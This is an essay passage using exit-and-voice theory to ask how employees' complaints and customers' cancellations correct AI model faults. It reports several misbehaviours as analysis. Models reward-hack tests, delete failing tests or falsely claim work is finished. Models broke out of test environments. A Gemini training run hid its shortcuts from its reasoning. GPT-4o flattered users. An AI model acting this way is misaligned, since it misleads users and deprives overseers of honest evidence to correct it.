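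AI researchers can credibly threaten to leave because they have somewhere better to go and their employers badly want to keep them. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that their scarcity gives them more power over their employers than other technology workers have. It cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and says that some earned $5 million or more a year. In the clearest case, OpenAI employees threatened to leave en masse after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, and the board took him back.

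The labour market can give employees back some of the leverage they lose when their lab bans rival models, but it gives much less to engineers who are easier to replace. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of agents grew. Even the scarcest researchers may not keep their leverage for long. Some told Axios that they see their opportunity shrinking because AI may take over more of the work of building AI.

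A resignation can also be as hard to interpret as a cancelled subscription. Axios reports that top researchers move for pay, equity ahead of a stock market listing, computing power, or freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Weng said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. A manager who loses two researchers in a month will probably think of money and computing power long before flaws in how the lab's own model behaves, unless the researchers mention those flaws.

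Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. He is probably right to worry if he wants employees to raise complaints. Someone with a good offer elsewhere and no attachment to the company is like the engineer in the game who left without complaining. Commitment to the mission may persuade her to argue before leaving.

### What the resignations were about

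Coxon's resignation reached far more people than an internal complaint could have. According to Newton, Coxon's post got 159 million views and Hubinger's reply got 41 million. Amodei then published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development. Wright points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still kept training more powerful models.

Coxon also kept using voice after he left. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, he spoke to demonstrators outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Hirschman's theory explains this well. Someone who leaves an organisation that is doing public harm still has to live with the harm, unlike a customer who gives up a bad restaurant. Hirschman thought such people might stay on to stop things getting worse, or leave and fight from outside. The danger of staying is that the worse the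 organisation gets, the more a loyal member can persuade herself that it needs her.

Coxon wasn't the first to leave over company policy. Newton mentions another Anthropic safety researcher who quit in February 2026, distressed by the pace of progress and the company's part in it. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with the technology. None of these resignations was mainly about how a model behaves in use, such as whether it flatters people or cheats on tests. Other resignations may have been, but an engineer who leaves because she is sick of checking a model's false claims is unlikely to make the news.

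Few faults in a model's everyday behaviour are worth resigning over, especially since a new employer's model would have faults too. Most complaints about such faults therefore come without a serious threat of resignation, even from employees who could easily leave.

Dangerous behaviour is different because it bears directly on whether a company should continue. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that models were becoming so good at recognising tests that they would increasingly seem aligned when they weren't. Some of the people Axios interviewed in November shared this worry, and some researchers wanted to halt all new training. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, after models had broken out of their test environments and after the July letter from employees of frontier labs. Nolan describes this as partly a response to the growing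 concern, though the models' behaviour alone might have been enough to cause it. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

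## How well does losing customers correct a model's behaviour?

Cancellations correct a model's everyday faults only if customers notice a fault, mind it, know of a better alternative and leave in large enough numbers, and the company then works out why they left. Employees' complaints about such faults are therefore not as weak beside cancellations as they look, even though they rarely come with a serious threat to resign.

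Some customers drop out at each step, so few end up cancelling. Suppose a lab has 100,000 subscribers and its new model starts inventing references. If 30 percent of them notice, half of those mind, 40 percent of those know of a better model and a quarter of those bother to cancel, the lab loses 1,500 people. If they leave over six months, that is 250 a month on top of the 3,000 or so who would have left anyway, which raises monthly churn only from 3 percent to 3.25 percent.

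### What customers notice and mind

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chat products in late 2025 and asked what frustrated them most. Of the 170 who answered that question, 22 percent mentioned hallucination, or stating false things as fact. Another 15 percent complained about refusals and content filters, and about 8 percent said that models ignored their instructions. Only five people, or 3 percent, mentioned sycophancy. The survey mostly reached technology enthusiasts on Reddit and in professional networks, so the general public probably notices these problems less.

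A user can catch an invented reference by looking it up. Flattery is harder to catch, and users enjoy it. Someone whose model tells her that her business plan is excellent has no reason to look for another model. She may learn that the plan was bad when the business fails, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

Hirschman discussed goods such as drugs and medical care, where the seller knows far more than the buyer. Economists usually assume that neither exit nor voice protects buyers of such goods, and look to regulation or professional ethics instead. Advice from an AI model is often such a good, because people ask for it when they don't know the answer. Programmers can spot faults more easily, since bad code often fails when they run it. Losing customers should therefore correct a model's coding faults sooner than its bad advice, except where the model hides the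 failure, for example by deleting the failing test.

### Somewhere better to go

Chat users can switch easily. Awan and colleagues found that 82 percent of the 170 users with complete answers had used at least two companies' models in the previous six months, and 53 percent had used three or more. But they may not gain much by switching. Average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The scores could also be close because many people had already moved to the model that suited them best.

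Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another main model, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Only 12 of 139 ChatGPT users had come from a competitor. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had tried something else first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit and first impressions, but people who had already left one model may be harder to please.

In the survey, 69 paying ChatGPT users also said what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 20 percent would switch to a competitor, 15 percent would stop using AI tools, most of the rest would keep their plan, and the others would move to a cheaper one. These figures probably overstate how many would leave over a behaviour fault, because every subscriber notices a price rise at once and knows exactly how bad it is. People also don't always do what they say they will in surveys.

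### Switching models without leaving the company

Businesses that pay for models by the token leave a better record than chat users do. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of usage, up from about 30 percent in September. In February, none of them had been released yet. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

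Many of the customers who left a model within weeks were moving to a newer one from the same company, so their leaving is weaker evidence that customers punish bad models than it appears. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it took usage mainly from older versions and hardly affected other companies' models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, finds that only 35 percent of the top ten models were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 85 percent of the top ten developers.

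A developer can therefore lose most of an old model's users and still keep them as customers. If some of them left the old model because of a fault, the developer would probably assume they moved because of the new release. Those users would also still face the fault if the new release shares it.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch models, because the service exists to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms on Azure used a single model in any given month. Most of the firms that used several still gave over 90 percent of their work to one. Azure's only widely used models at the time came from OpenAI, so even the firms that used several were mostly choosing among one company's models.

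*State of AI*, a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that certain groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than people who came later (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). A firm needs such inert customers while it repairs a fault, but a firm with many of them may be under little pressure to start.

### Working out why they left

Many unhappy users don't cancel. Someone who uses three models can take her legal questions to a different one and keep her subscription to the first for everything else. Among the 45 Claude users in the survey by Awan and colleagues, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which may mean that people try other models well before they cancel. About half of the ChatGPT users were on free plans, so they had no subscription to cancel. A company could still see their usage fall, but only if it monitored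 usage.

In the company's accounts, a subscriber who cancels because the model lied to her looks the same as one who cancels over something no change to the model would fix, such as a military contract or the executives' politics. The company can ask subscribers why they cancelled, but then it is relying on voice. A campaign that gets thousands of people to cancel for a stated reason is therefore more useful to managers than the same number of silent cancellations, provided that the people who left shared that reason.

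### Competition as collusive behaviour

Exit also fails if every supplier has the same fault. Dissatisfied customers move between equally bad suppliers, and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The suppliers are then as safe from their customers' anger as if they had colluded, a situation Hirschman called "competition as collusive behavior".

Suppose three labs have a million subscribers each, and all their models claim to have finished work that they haven't. Every month, 5 percent of each lab's subscribers leave in frustration, and half of them go to each of the other two labs. Each lab loses 50,000 subscribers and gains 50,000, so its revenue stays the same.

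Hirschman was thinking of firms that see only their total sales. A subscription company can count departures separately from sign-ups, so each of these labs would know that 50,000 people had left. But all three would have the same churn, and managers could reasonably conclude that 5 percent was normal for the industry.

The labs would also have a strong reason to fix the fault if they understood it. The first to fix it would stop losing 50,000 subscribers a month while still gaining 50,000 from the other two. So this kind of accidental collusion should last only until a lab recognises the cause and learns how to remove it.

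Both conditions are plausible for some faults of current models. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that the leading models learn from largely overlapping data, have similar architectures and go through related kinds of alignment training. The paper is about AI agents that shop for people, which may all favour the same few products, but models developed in such similar ways could easily pick up the same faults too. Hallucination was a leading complaint about every major chat product in the survey by Awan and colleagues. Several labs' models also seem to cheat on tests, judging by the cases Samuel Marks raised when he backed Jacob Coxon.

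The labs' models differ more in manner and in what they refuse to do than in honesty. Users could tell GPT-5 from GPT-4o within hours, and people choose xAI's Grok largely for its looser content policy. Customers who dislike a model's tone or refusals can switch to another, so exit should put more pressure on a lab over its model's tone than over its honesty. All models are dishonest to some degree, so a lab with a more honest model could still win customers, but only if they could see the difference.

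### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

Customers who complain don't necessarily ask for better behaviour. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it in August 2025, after users protested and some talked of spending their money elsewhere. It later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) tracks the protest over eight months through 61,846 posts on X from 6,270 accounts.

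Leaving was not what most of these people wanted to discuss. Only about 2 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as other companies' models. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an emotional relationship with it, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. (A post could count under two reasons.)

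Lai uses Hirschman's theory to explain why users said little about switching. Many thought of their companion as part of GPT-4o itself, and one wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". For these users, no other company sold the same thing, so protest was the only response left. They were in much the same position as employees who can't use a rival's model, although they could stop paying. OpenAI had no way of knowing how many of the protesters would stop.

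The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only about six more months. Even during that time, the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation when the user had chosen GPT-4o, as the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and on 13 February it did. Wu found that posting peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. The number of paying customers who still used GPT-4o probably mattered more to OpenAI than the number of posts, but we can't work out that number from the posts.

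OpenAI regarded part of what these users loved as a fault. It had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In a post he later deleted, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to fight its removal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes that regulators may have to act on such behaviour before many people become attached to it.

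The users also had reasonable grounds for complaint. In the posts that Lai studied, some said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and others had built their work around it. A model can also be warm without being dishonest, so users could want the warmth back without wanting flattery. But customers sometimes like a model's faults, so a company that judged its models only by whether customers stayed would have had no reason to separate warmth from flattery.

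### Harms to people who aren't customers

Suppose a marketing agency uses a model to write 500 fake restaurant reviews, and the model quickly produces convincing ones. The agency is happy with them, and the diners who trust them aren't the lab's customers, so nobody cancels. If the model had refused, the agency might well have switched to a lab whose model would write them.

Exit can therefore push a lab towards harming outsiders. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, refusals and filters were the second most common frustration, and the 26 Grok users gave its content policy as their strongest reason for choosing it. Many of those refusals were probably foolish, and users were right to resent them. But when customers leave over refusals, the lab can't tell from their leaving which refusals were foolish and which protected somebody.

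Hirschman thought that customers walk away from bad-tasting food and ugly cars but protest about unsafe food and dangerous cars, which offers some hope here. However, a diner or driver is in danger herself, so she has a selfish reason to act as well as a public-spirited one. The agency has no selfish reason to object to its fake reviews, so somebody has to object on the diners' behalf.

Hirschman found an example of this among shareholders. Investors who disliked a company's management had traditionally sold their shares. But around 1970, when campaigners challenged General Motors and other companies over issues like pollution and racial discrimination, several large universities kept their shares and used their votes and influence instead. A book from the debate at Yale recommended selling only after voice had failed.

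### A model of voting and boycotting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models this choice formally. A company's pollution does harm worth *h* to the world, and the company could stop polluting by paying *d*. If *h* is greater than *d*, society is better off when the company stops. The harm is spread over so many people that no single investor or customer notices her own share, so purely selfish people would do nothing.

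The model assumes that some people care a little about others. When they make a decision, they value a dollar's benefit to somebody else at λ dollars, where λ is between 0 and 1. The model also assumes that everyone knows *h* and *d*, and that shareholders can hold a binding vote on whether the company cleans up.

Take a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company. Cleaning up costs her *sd*. Everyone else gains *h*, less the (1 − *s*)*d* that the other shareholders pay. She votes for it if

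λ[*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > *sd*

If she owns a tiny part of the company, *s* is almost zero and so is the right-hand side. She then votes to clean up whenever *h* is greater than *d*, as long as λ is above zero. This leads to Broccardo and colleagues' main result, that voting produces the best outcome for society if most shareholders hold small stakes in many companies and are even slightly public-spirited.

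Their example is DuPont, which in 1984 had to choose between burning a toxic chemical called PFOA and releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm. DuPont released it. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had burned the chemical, so she would have needed hardly any concern for others to vote for it. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of DuPont and would have lost $3.8 million. They would have voted for it only if λ was above about 0.01. (Broccardo and colleagues stress that this is a hypothetical calculation, and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.)

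Boycotts do worse for two reasons. A customer who boycotts pays the higher price of the clean product herself, whereas a vote makes every shareholder contribute, including those who voted against. Other people also undo part of her effort, because the dirty product gets cheaper when she stops buying it and they buy more. If a fraction *v* of customers boycott, the number of companies that clean up is

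*vN* − *v*(1 − *v*)*d*/*t*

where *N* is the number of companies and *t* is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. With 100 companies and *d*/*t* at 50, a boycott by 20 percent of customers cleans up 12 companies instead of 20.

A boycott starts only if λ*h* is at least three-quarters of *d* for the most public-spirited customers. With DuPont's numbers, their λ would have to be at least 0.04, four times what the Bronfmans would have needed to vote for the incinerator.

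Exit has some advantages. If most shareholders are purely selfish, they will vote to pollute, but a boycott by the minority can still achieve something. Broccardo and colleagues also concede that boycotts attract more publicity than votes and can change what people care about, which their model leaves out. They cite Friedman's 1985 study of 90 boycotts, 24 of which at least partly achieved their aims, and research by King which suggests that boycotts succeed mostly by hurting a company's reputation rather than its sales. A boycott that works this way relies a good deal on voice. A campaign to cancel chatbot subscriptions might also do more through news coverage than through lost fees.

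A boycott can also make companies pay for a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents. Once a company has given in, boycotters are tempted to go back to the cheaper product, and this temptation weakens the threat of a boycott from the start.

### Are employees like the public-spirited shareholders?

Employees with shares have much the same incentives as the small investor. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has an AI model that is helping fraudsters, and a repair would cost the lab $1 billion but save outsiders $3 billion. The engineer who owns $2 million of the lab's stock would bear $2,000 of the cost, while everyone else combined would gain about $2 billion net. In the economic model, she favours the repair if λ is above one in a million. A founder who owns 2 percent of the lab would lose $20 million and would favour the repair only if λ was above about 0.01, like the Bronfmans.

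This calculation may make the engineer look more selfless than she is. It treats every dollar she loses alike, but someone whose savings and career both depend on one company may worry more about its profits than a diversified investor would. However, people who join a lab for its mission probably care more about outsiders than the average shareholder does, and may even care too much about the harm and too little about the cost. Broccardo and colleagues show that shareholders who ignore the cost to others vote for repairs that aren't worth making, and employees could press for such repairs too.

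The bigger difference is that employees don't get a vote on what the AI model does. In Broccardo and colleagues' economic model, voice works better than exit because managers have to follow the vote. They mention that workers and customers can complain, but don't analyse complaints. Employees who own shares can vote them, but founders who expect trouble can keep most of the votes by creating a second class of shares. The finding that voice beats exit is therefore weak evidence about employees' complaints, which managers are free to ignore. It does suggest that if a lab let its staff vote on repairs like this one, they would often choose what was best for outsiders.

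Employees can also exit in a way that customers can't, by refusing to work for the company. Broccardo and colleagues argue that workers can boycott a company much as customers do, and that this is more likely to succeed when the company would struggle to replace them, as with some highly qualified staff. If a company has few competitors for such workers and enough of them refuse to work for a polluter, they can make it clean up at no cost to themselves. Where many companies compete for workers, those who care about pollution accept lower pay at a clean company, while dirty companies pay more to hire people who don't. A lab that loses a researcher over its model's harm to outsiders may only have to pay her replacement a little more.

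## Which faults do employees notice, and which do they miss?

The faults employees can complain about depend on what they use the model for and which version they use. An engineer who owns shares in her lab might want it to stop its model from helping fraudsters, but she is unlikely to learn of the problem from her own work, because she mostly uses the model to write and fix code.

The table sorts some faults by who is likely to notice them in ordinary use.

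| Fault | Employees | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Code that fails when it runs | Notice quickly | Programmers notice quickly |
| Ignored instructions | Notice | Notice |
| False reports of finished work | Notice if they check | Notice if they check |
| Flattery of lonely users | Seldom encounter it | Encounter it, but may enjoy it |
| Poor answers in a language few staff speak | Seldom encounter them | Notice clumsy wording, but not always wrong facts |
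| Faults only in the public version | Miss them if they use another version | Notice, but may not know the cause |
| Shortcuts that the model takes without mentioning them | Miss them | Miss them |

### Faults that get in the way of work

If a function crashes, the engineer who asked for it finds out within minutes. She can also tell when the model has edited a file she told it to leave alone. A false claim that a task is finished is harder to catch because she has to check the work, but a colleague who tries to use the work often discovers the problem.

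Employees can notice such faults before a model goes on sale, even when its test scores are good. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with impressive benchmark results. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, relays a Bloomberg report that some employees had found its real-world performance didn't always match those results. Their doubts were mainly about coding, according to 鲍 in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*. One person singled out front-end design, which covers how an app or website looks and responds. An automatic test may check only that a page's buttons work, so it can miss an ugly design that an engineer would see at a glance.

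Other employees disagreed. One who knew the model's development well told Bloomberg that people inside Google broadly agreed that Gemini 4 was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with real coding tasks. Google called the criticism inaccurate. Some of the disagreement could reflect different jobs, since one source rated the model highly at extracting information from video. If managers had heard only from people working on video, they would have had little reason to worry.

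鲍 also explains why staff may be a useful check on benchmark scores. Customers rely heavily on those scores when they judge models, which encourages labs to train for the tests. Two people familiar with Gemini 4 thought it had been trained this way. Customers would presumably discover a gap between scores and performance, but only after they had started using the model.

Eric von Hippel used the term lead users for people who have a need well before most of the market does and would gain a lot from a solution. Tim Schweisfurth and Christina Raasch (2015) use the term embedded lead users for employees like these, who are lead users of their own company's product.

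Few customers are likely to use agents as heavily as Anthropic's engineers do, so those engineers should be among the first to find out what goes wrong when, say, 30 agents work on the same code over a weekend. If they complain and the company fixes the problem, customers who try the same thing a year later may never encounter it.

But an expert user can be a poor guide to what bothers ordinary customers. She knows to start a new session when the model's answers become confused, to ask for proof that the tests passed, and to change a setting when the answers seem shallow. A beginner knows none of this, so the same fault causes him much more trouble. The expert may have worked around it so often that she forgets to mention it.

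### Faults that mostly affect other people

Engineers don't usually ask their employer's coding tool about personal worries, such as whether their friends secretly dislike them. Some customers do ask chatbots such questions, including many of those who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Much of the harm flattery does to these users could build up over months of private conversations. An employee who tries the same model for an hour may see nothing wrong with a few compliments, although some of OpenAI's testers did feel uneasy about a version of GPT-4o before its release.

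Employees can also miss faults that appear only in certain languages. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, ten of whom speak Tamil, and all ten use English at work. If the model's medical advice is worse in Tamil, the staff will probably never find out by using the model themselves. Tamil-speaking customers would notice awkward grammar but might trust a wrong dose. They might also assume that every company's model is bad at Tamil and see no reason to switch.

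Employees are also too few to notice rare faults. Suppose the 5,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with the model, and customers have 200 million between them. Employees would see a fault that ruins one conversation in 500,000 about once every five working days, while customers would see it 400 times a day. Each employee who saw it could reasonably take it for a fluke. If the fault arose only in conversations about eating disorders, say, employees might never see it.

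A lab can reduce these gaps by paying people to test the model in Tamil or by assigning staff to read customers' complaints. Employees can then complain on behalf of users whose problems they don't share. But somebody has to collect this information, because employees wouldn't get it just from being unable to use a rival's model.

### When staff and customers use different versions

Amazon kept its engineers on Kiro partly so they would find Kiro's faults. This can work only if employees use the same product as customers. Anthropic has twice had to explain why the quality of Claude's work fell for customers, and both times its staff and tests had been slow to reveal the problem.

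Customers began reporting worse answers in August 2025. The reports looked like normal variation at first, but three separate bugs were the cause, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, the trouble affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

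Anthropic was running Claude on three types of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so two customers could have described quite different faults. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's explanation, indicates that Anthropic had no clear way to connect online complaints with its own recent changes. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had remedies in place for all three bugs by 12 September, more than a month after the first reports.

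The company's evaluations had missed the decline. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a model makes an error and then corrects it, a test that grades only the final answer records a success, even though a customer would have waited longer and perhaps lost some confidence in the model.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at customers' conversations, especially ones that customers hadn't reported as feedback. An engineer who gets a bad result can show a colleague the whole session. A customer can come close to this by submitting the conversation as feedback. If a customer cancels without reporting anything, the company loses the subscription and its engineers may not be allowed to read the conversation.

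Claude Code had a different set of problems in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about six weeks of trouble to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
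- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude carried on working but increasingly lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

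Anthropic and its customers judged the trade-off in changing the reasoning effort differently. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, but customers soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most customers stayed on medium. Engineers who know the program well probably change such settings without much thought, so a bad default bothers them less.

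Engineers would have recognised the bug in idle sessions as soon as they encountered it, but it got past human and automated code reviews, several types of software test, and the staff's own use. Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment only inside the company, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

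Anthropic tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no decline. When Anthropic later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. If that meant three more failures in every hundred tasks, an engineer who gave Claude ten tasks a day would see about one extra failure every three days and could easily blame it on the tasks.

Many employees were also using a version of Claude Code that Anthropic keeps for testing new features. Anthropic has since promised to put more of its staff on the exact version the public uses. It can't sensibly move everyone, because somebody has to test new features before customers get them. Even on the same version, employees may miss some consequences of a bug. Anthropic believes the idle-session bug also made customers use up their allowances faster, and its own engineers presumably aren't limited to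 a subscriber's allowance.

The 2026 episode is evidence for voice over exit, but the feedback that helped came from customers. Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because people used its feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Some outsiders put in a lot of work; InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Anthropic had a reason to be gracious to annoyed customers, but its admission that its own staff and tests had missed these faults is embarrassing enough to be credible.

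Several customers also said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). The cancellations may have made Anthropic look harder for the cause, but they could hardly have revealed that one of the faults began when a session had been idle for an hour.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentions

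Some faults cause no visible problem for customers or employees to complain about. One is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it partly to catch such shortcuts.

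Training can affect this evidence, as Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026 alongside its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts.

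Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a sample of work at the start, and that the number then rose by 26 percent, in line with those features. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and kept quiet about 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and keeping quiet about 46. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled. (The 61 percent fall counts words rather than shortcuts, so it can be much larger than the fall from 89 to 80.)

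In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty caused the drop. Google was analysing a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the stakes were low, but the same mistake in a larger run could affect a model that people use.

A customer whose model takes hidden shortcuts would have little reason to leave. She asks for code that passes her tests and gets it. If the code fails months later on a case the tests didn't cover, she may blame the tests or her own instructions. She also can't choose a rival whose model takes fewer hidden shortcuts, because she can't see the rival's shortcuts either.

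An employee who used the model would have the same difficulty. If she also read its reasoning, she could be worse informed than a colleague who hadn't read it, because she would see far less talk of hacking and might conclude that the model had improved.

Complaints could even help to create the problem. If engineers report every day that the model writes that it has decided to fake a result, busy trainers might penalise that sort of sentence. The complaints would stop, and the trainers would think they had fixed the fault. Google gave its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It would be better to change the tasks or the scoring so that faking a result no longer raises the model's score.

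Google's researchers found the pattern by comparing what the solutions contained with what was disclosed in the reasoning. They were employees too, but they knew about the fault because they had measured it. They could then raise it with the people who train the models, so voice can still matter once somebody has detected the fault.

Sometimes the right measurement doesn't exist when a company releases a model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than any current model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that tests for it came later. The ability isn't necessarily a fault, but it makes the model's reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. Customers and employees could have used the model every day without discovering the ability.

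### When agents do most of the work

Employees may also stop noticing faults they could easily see, because they no longer read much of the model's output. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. Its share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

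People still supervise this work. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers review Claude's code before merging it. At Google, about 88 percent of code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google concluded that humans remain involved even as AI takes over parts of its research. But someone can steer an agent by telling it to try a different approach without reading the code it has already written.

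Employees also have limited time to read the agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic work for six hours for every hour an employee works. If an employee spends half her time checking, she has five minutes for each hour of the agents' work. She might find out whether the program runs, but she is much less likely to find a test that an agent weakened without telling her.

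Employees can miss more faults as agents improve. WinBuzzer reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's most open-ended internal engineering tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. When Claude failed at about three in four of these tasks, employees had to expect mistakes, and a failure rate of one in four still gives them a good reason to check. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, they'll have to read about a hundred pieces of work to find one failure, and they may well stop reading carefully before they find it.

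Employees also delegate work that they don't know how to judge. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and studied how its teams used Claude. Security staff, for example, used it to analyse unfamiliar code, and safety researchers used it to visualise their data. A safety researcher who knows her data can see that a chart is wrong, but she may not recognise badly written code behind it, just as a customer may not recognise bad medical advice.

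About 9 percent of the tasks in Claude Code were small repairs and improvements that people said they would normally have put off. These are useful, but someone who didn't think a job was worth doing is unlikely to spend long checking it.

Agents can also correct a fault before it annoys anyone. Suppose one agent falsely reports that it has fixed a bug, and a second agent runs the tests, finds the bug and fixes it. The engineer gets working code, perhaps 20 minutes late. The company pays for the extra computing, but she has no bad experience to report. Similarly, Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect the 2025 bugs because Claude could recover from its mistakes.

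An engineer's complaints may also become less specific when she hands whole projects to agents. If she reads every line, she can report that the model deleted a particular test, but if she returns to a finished project in the morning, she may know only that it took all night and doesn't quite work. That is closer to what a dissatisfied customer could have told the company. She can still give the trainers a log of everything the agents did, but somebody has to read it to find out what went wrong.

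Another AI model could look for these faults. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code changes that had caused the idle-session bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, which human reviewers had missed, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. A good automated reviewer could catch some faults that neither employees nor customers would have reported until much later. It works best when it can compare the code with what the code should do. If it relies on another model's written reasoning, it can miss a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, just as a person would.

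## What happened when employees' judgement and user figures disagreed?

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Employees sensed that something was wrong with the new version, but its user figures looked excellent. OpenAI relied on the figures and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after finishing the release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

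OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault got into the model. OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

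The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter her. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20 percent, the honest answer totals 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favours honesty. At 50 percent, the totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours flattery. The change happens at 37.5 percent, so a team could raise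 the weight for some time before the model started to flatter people.

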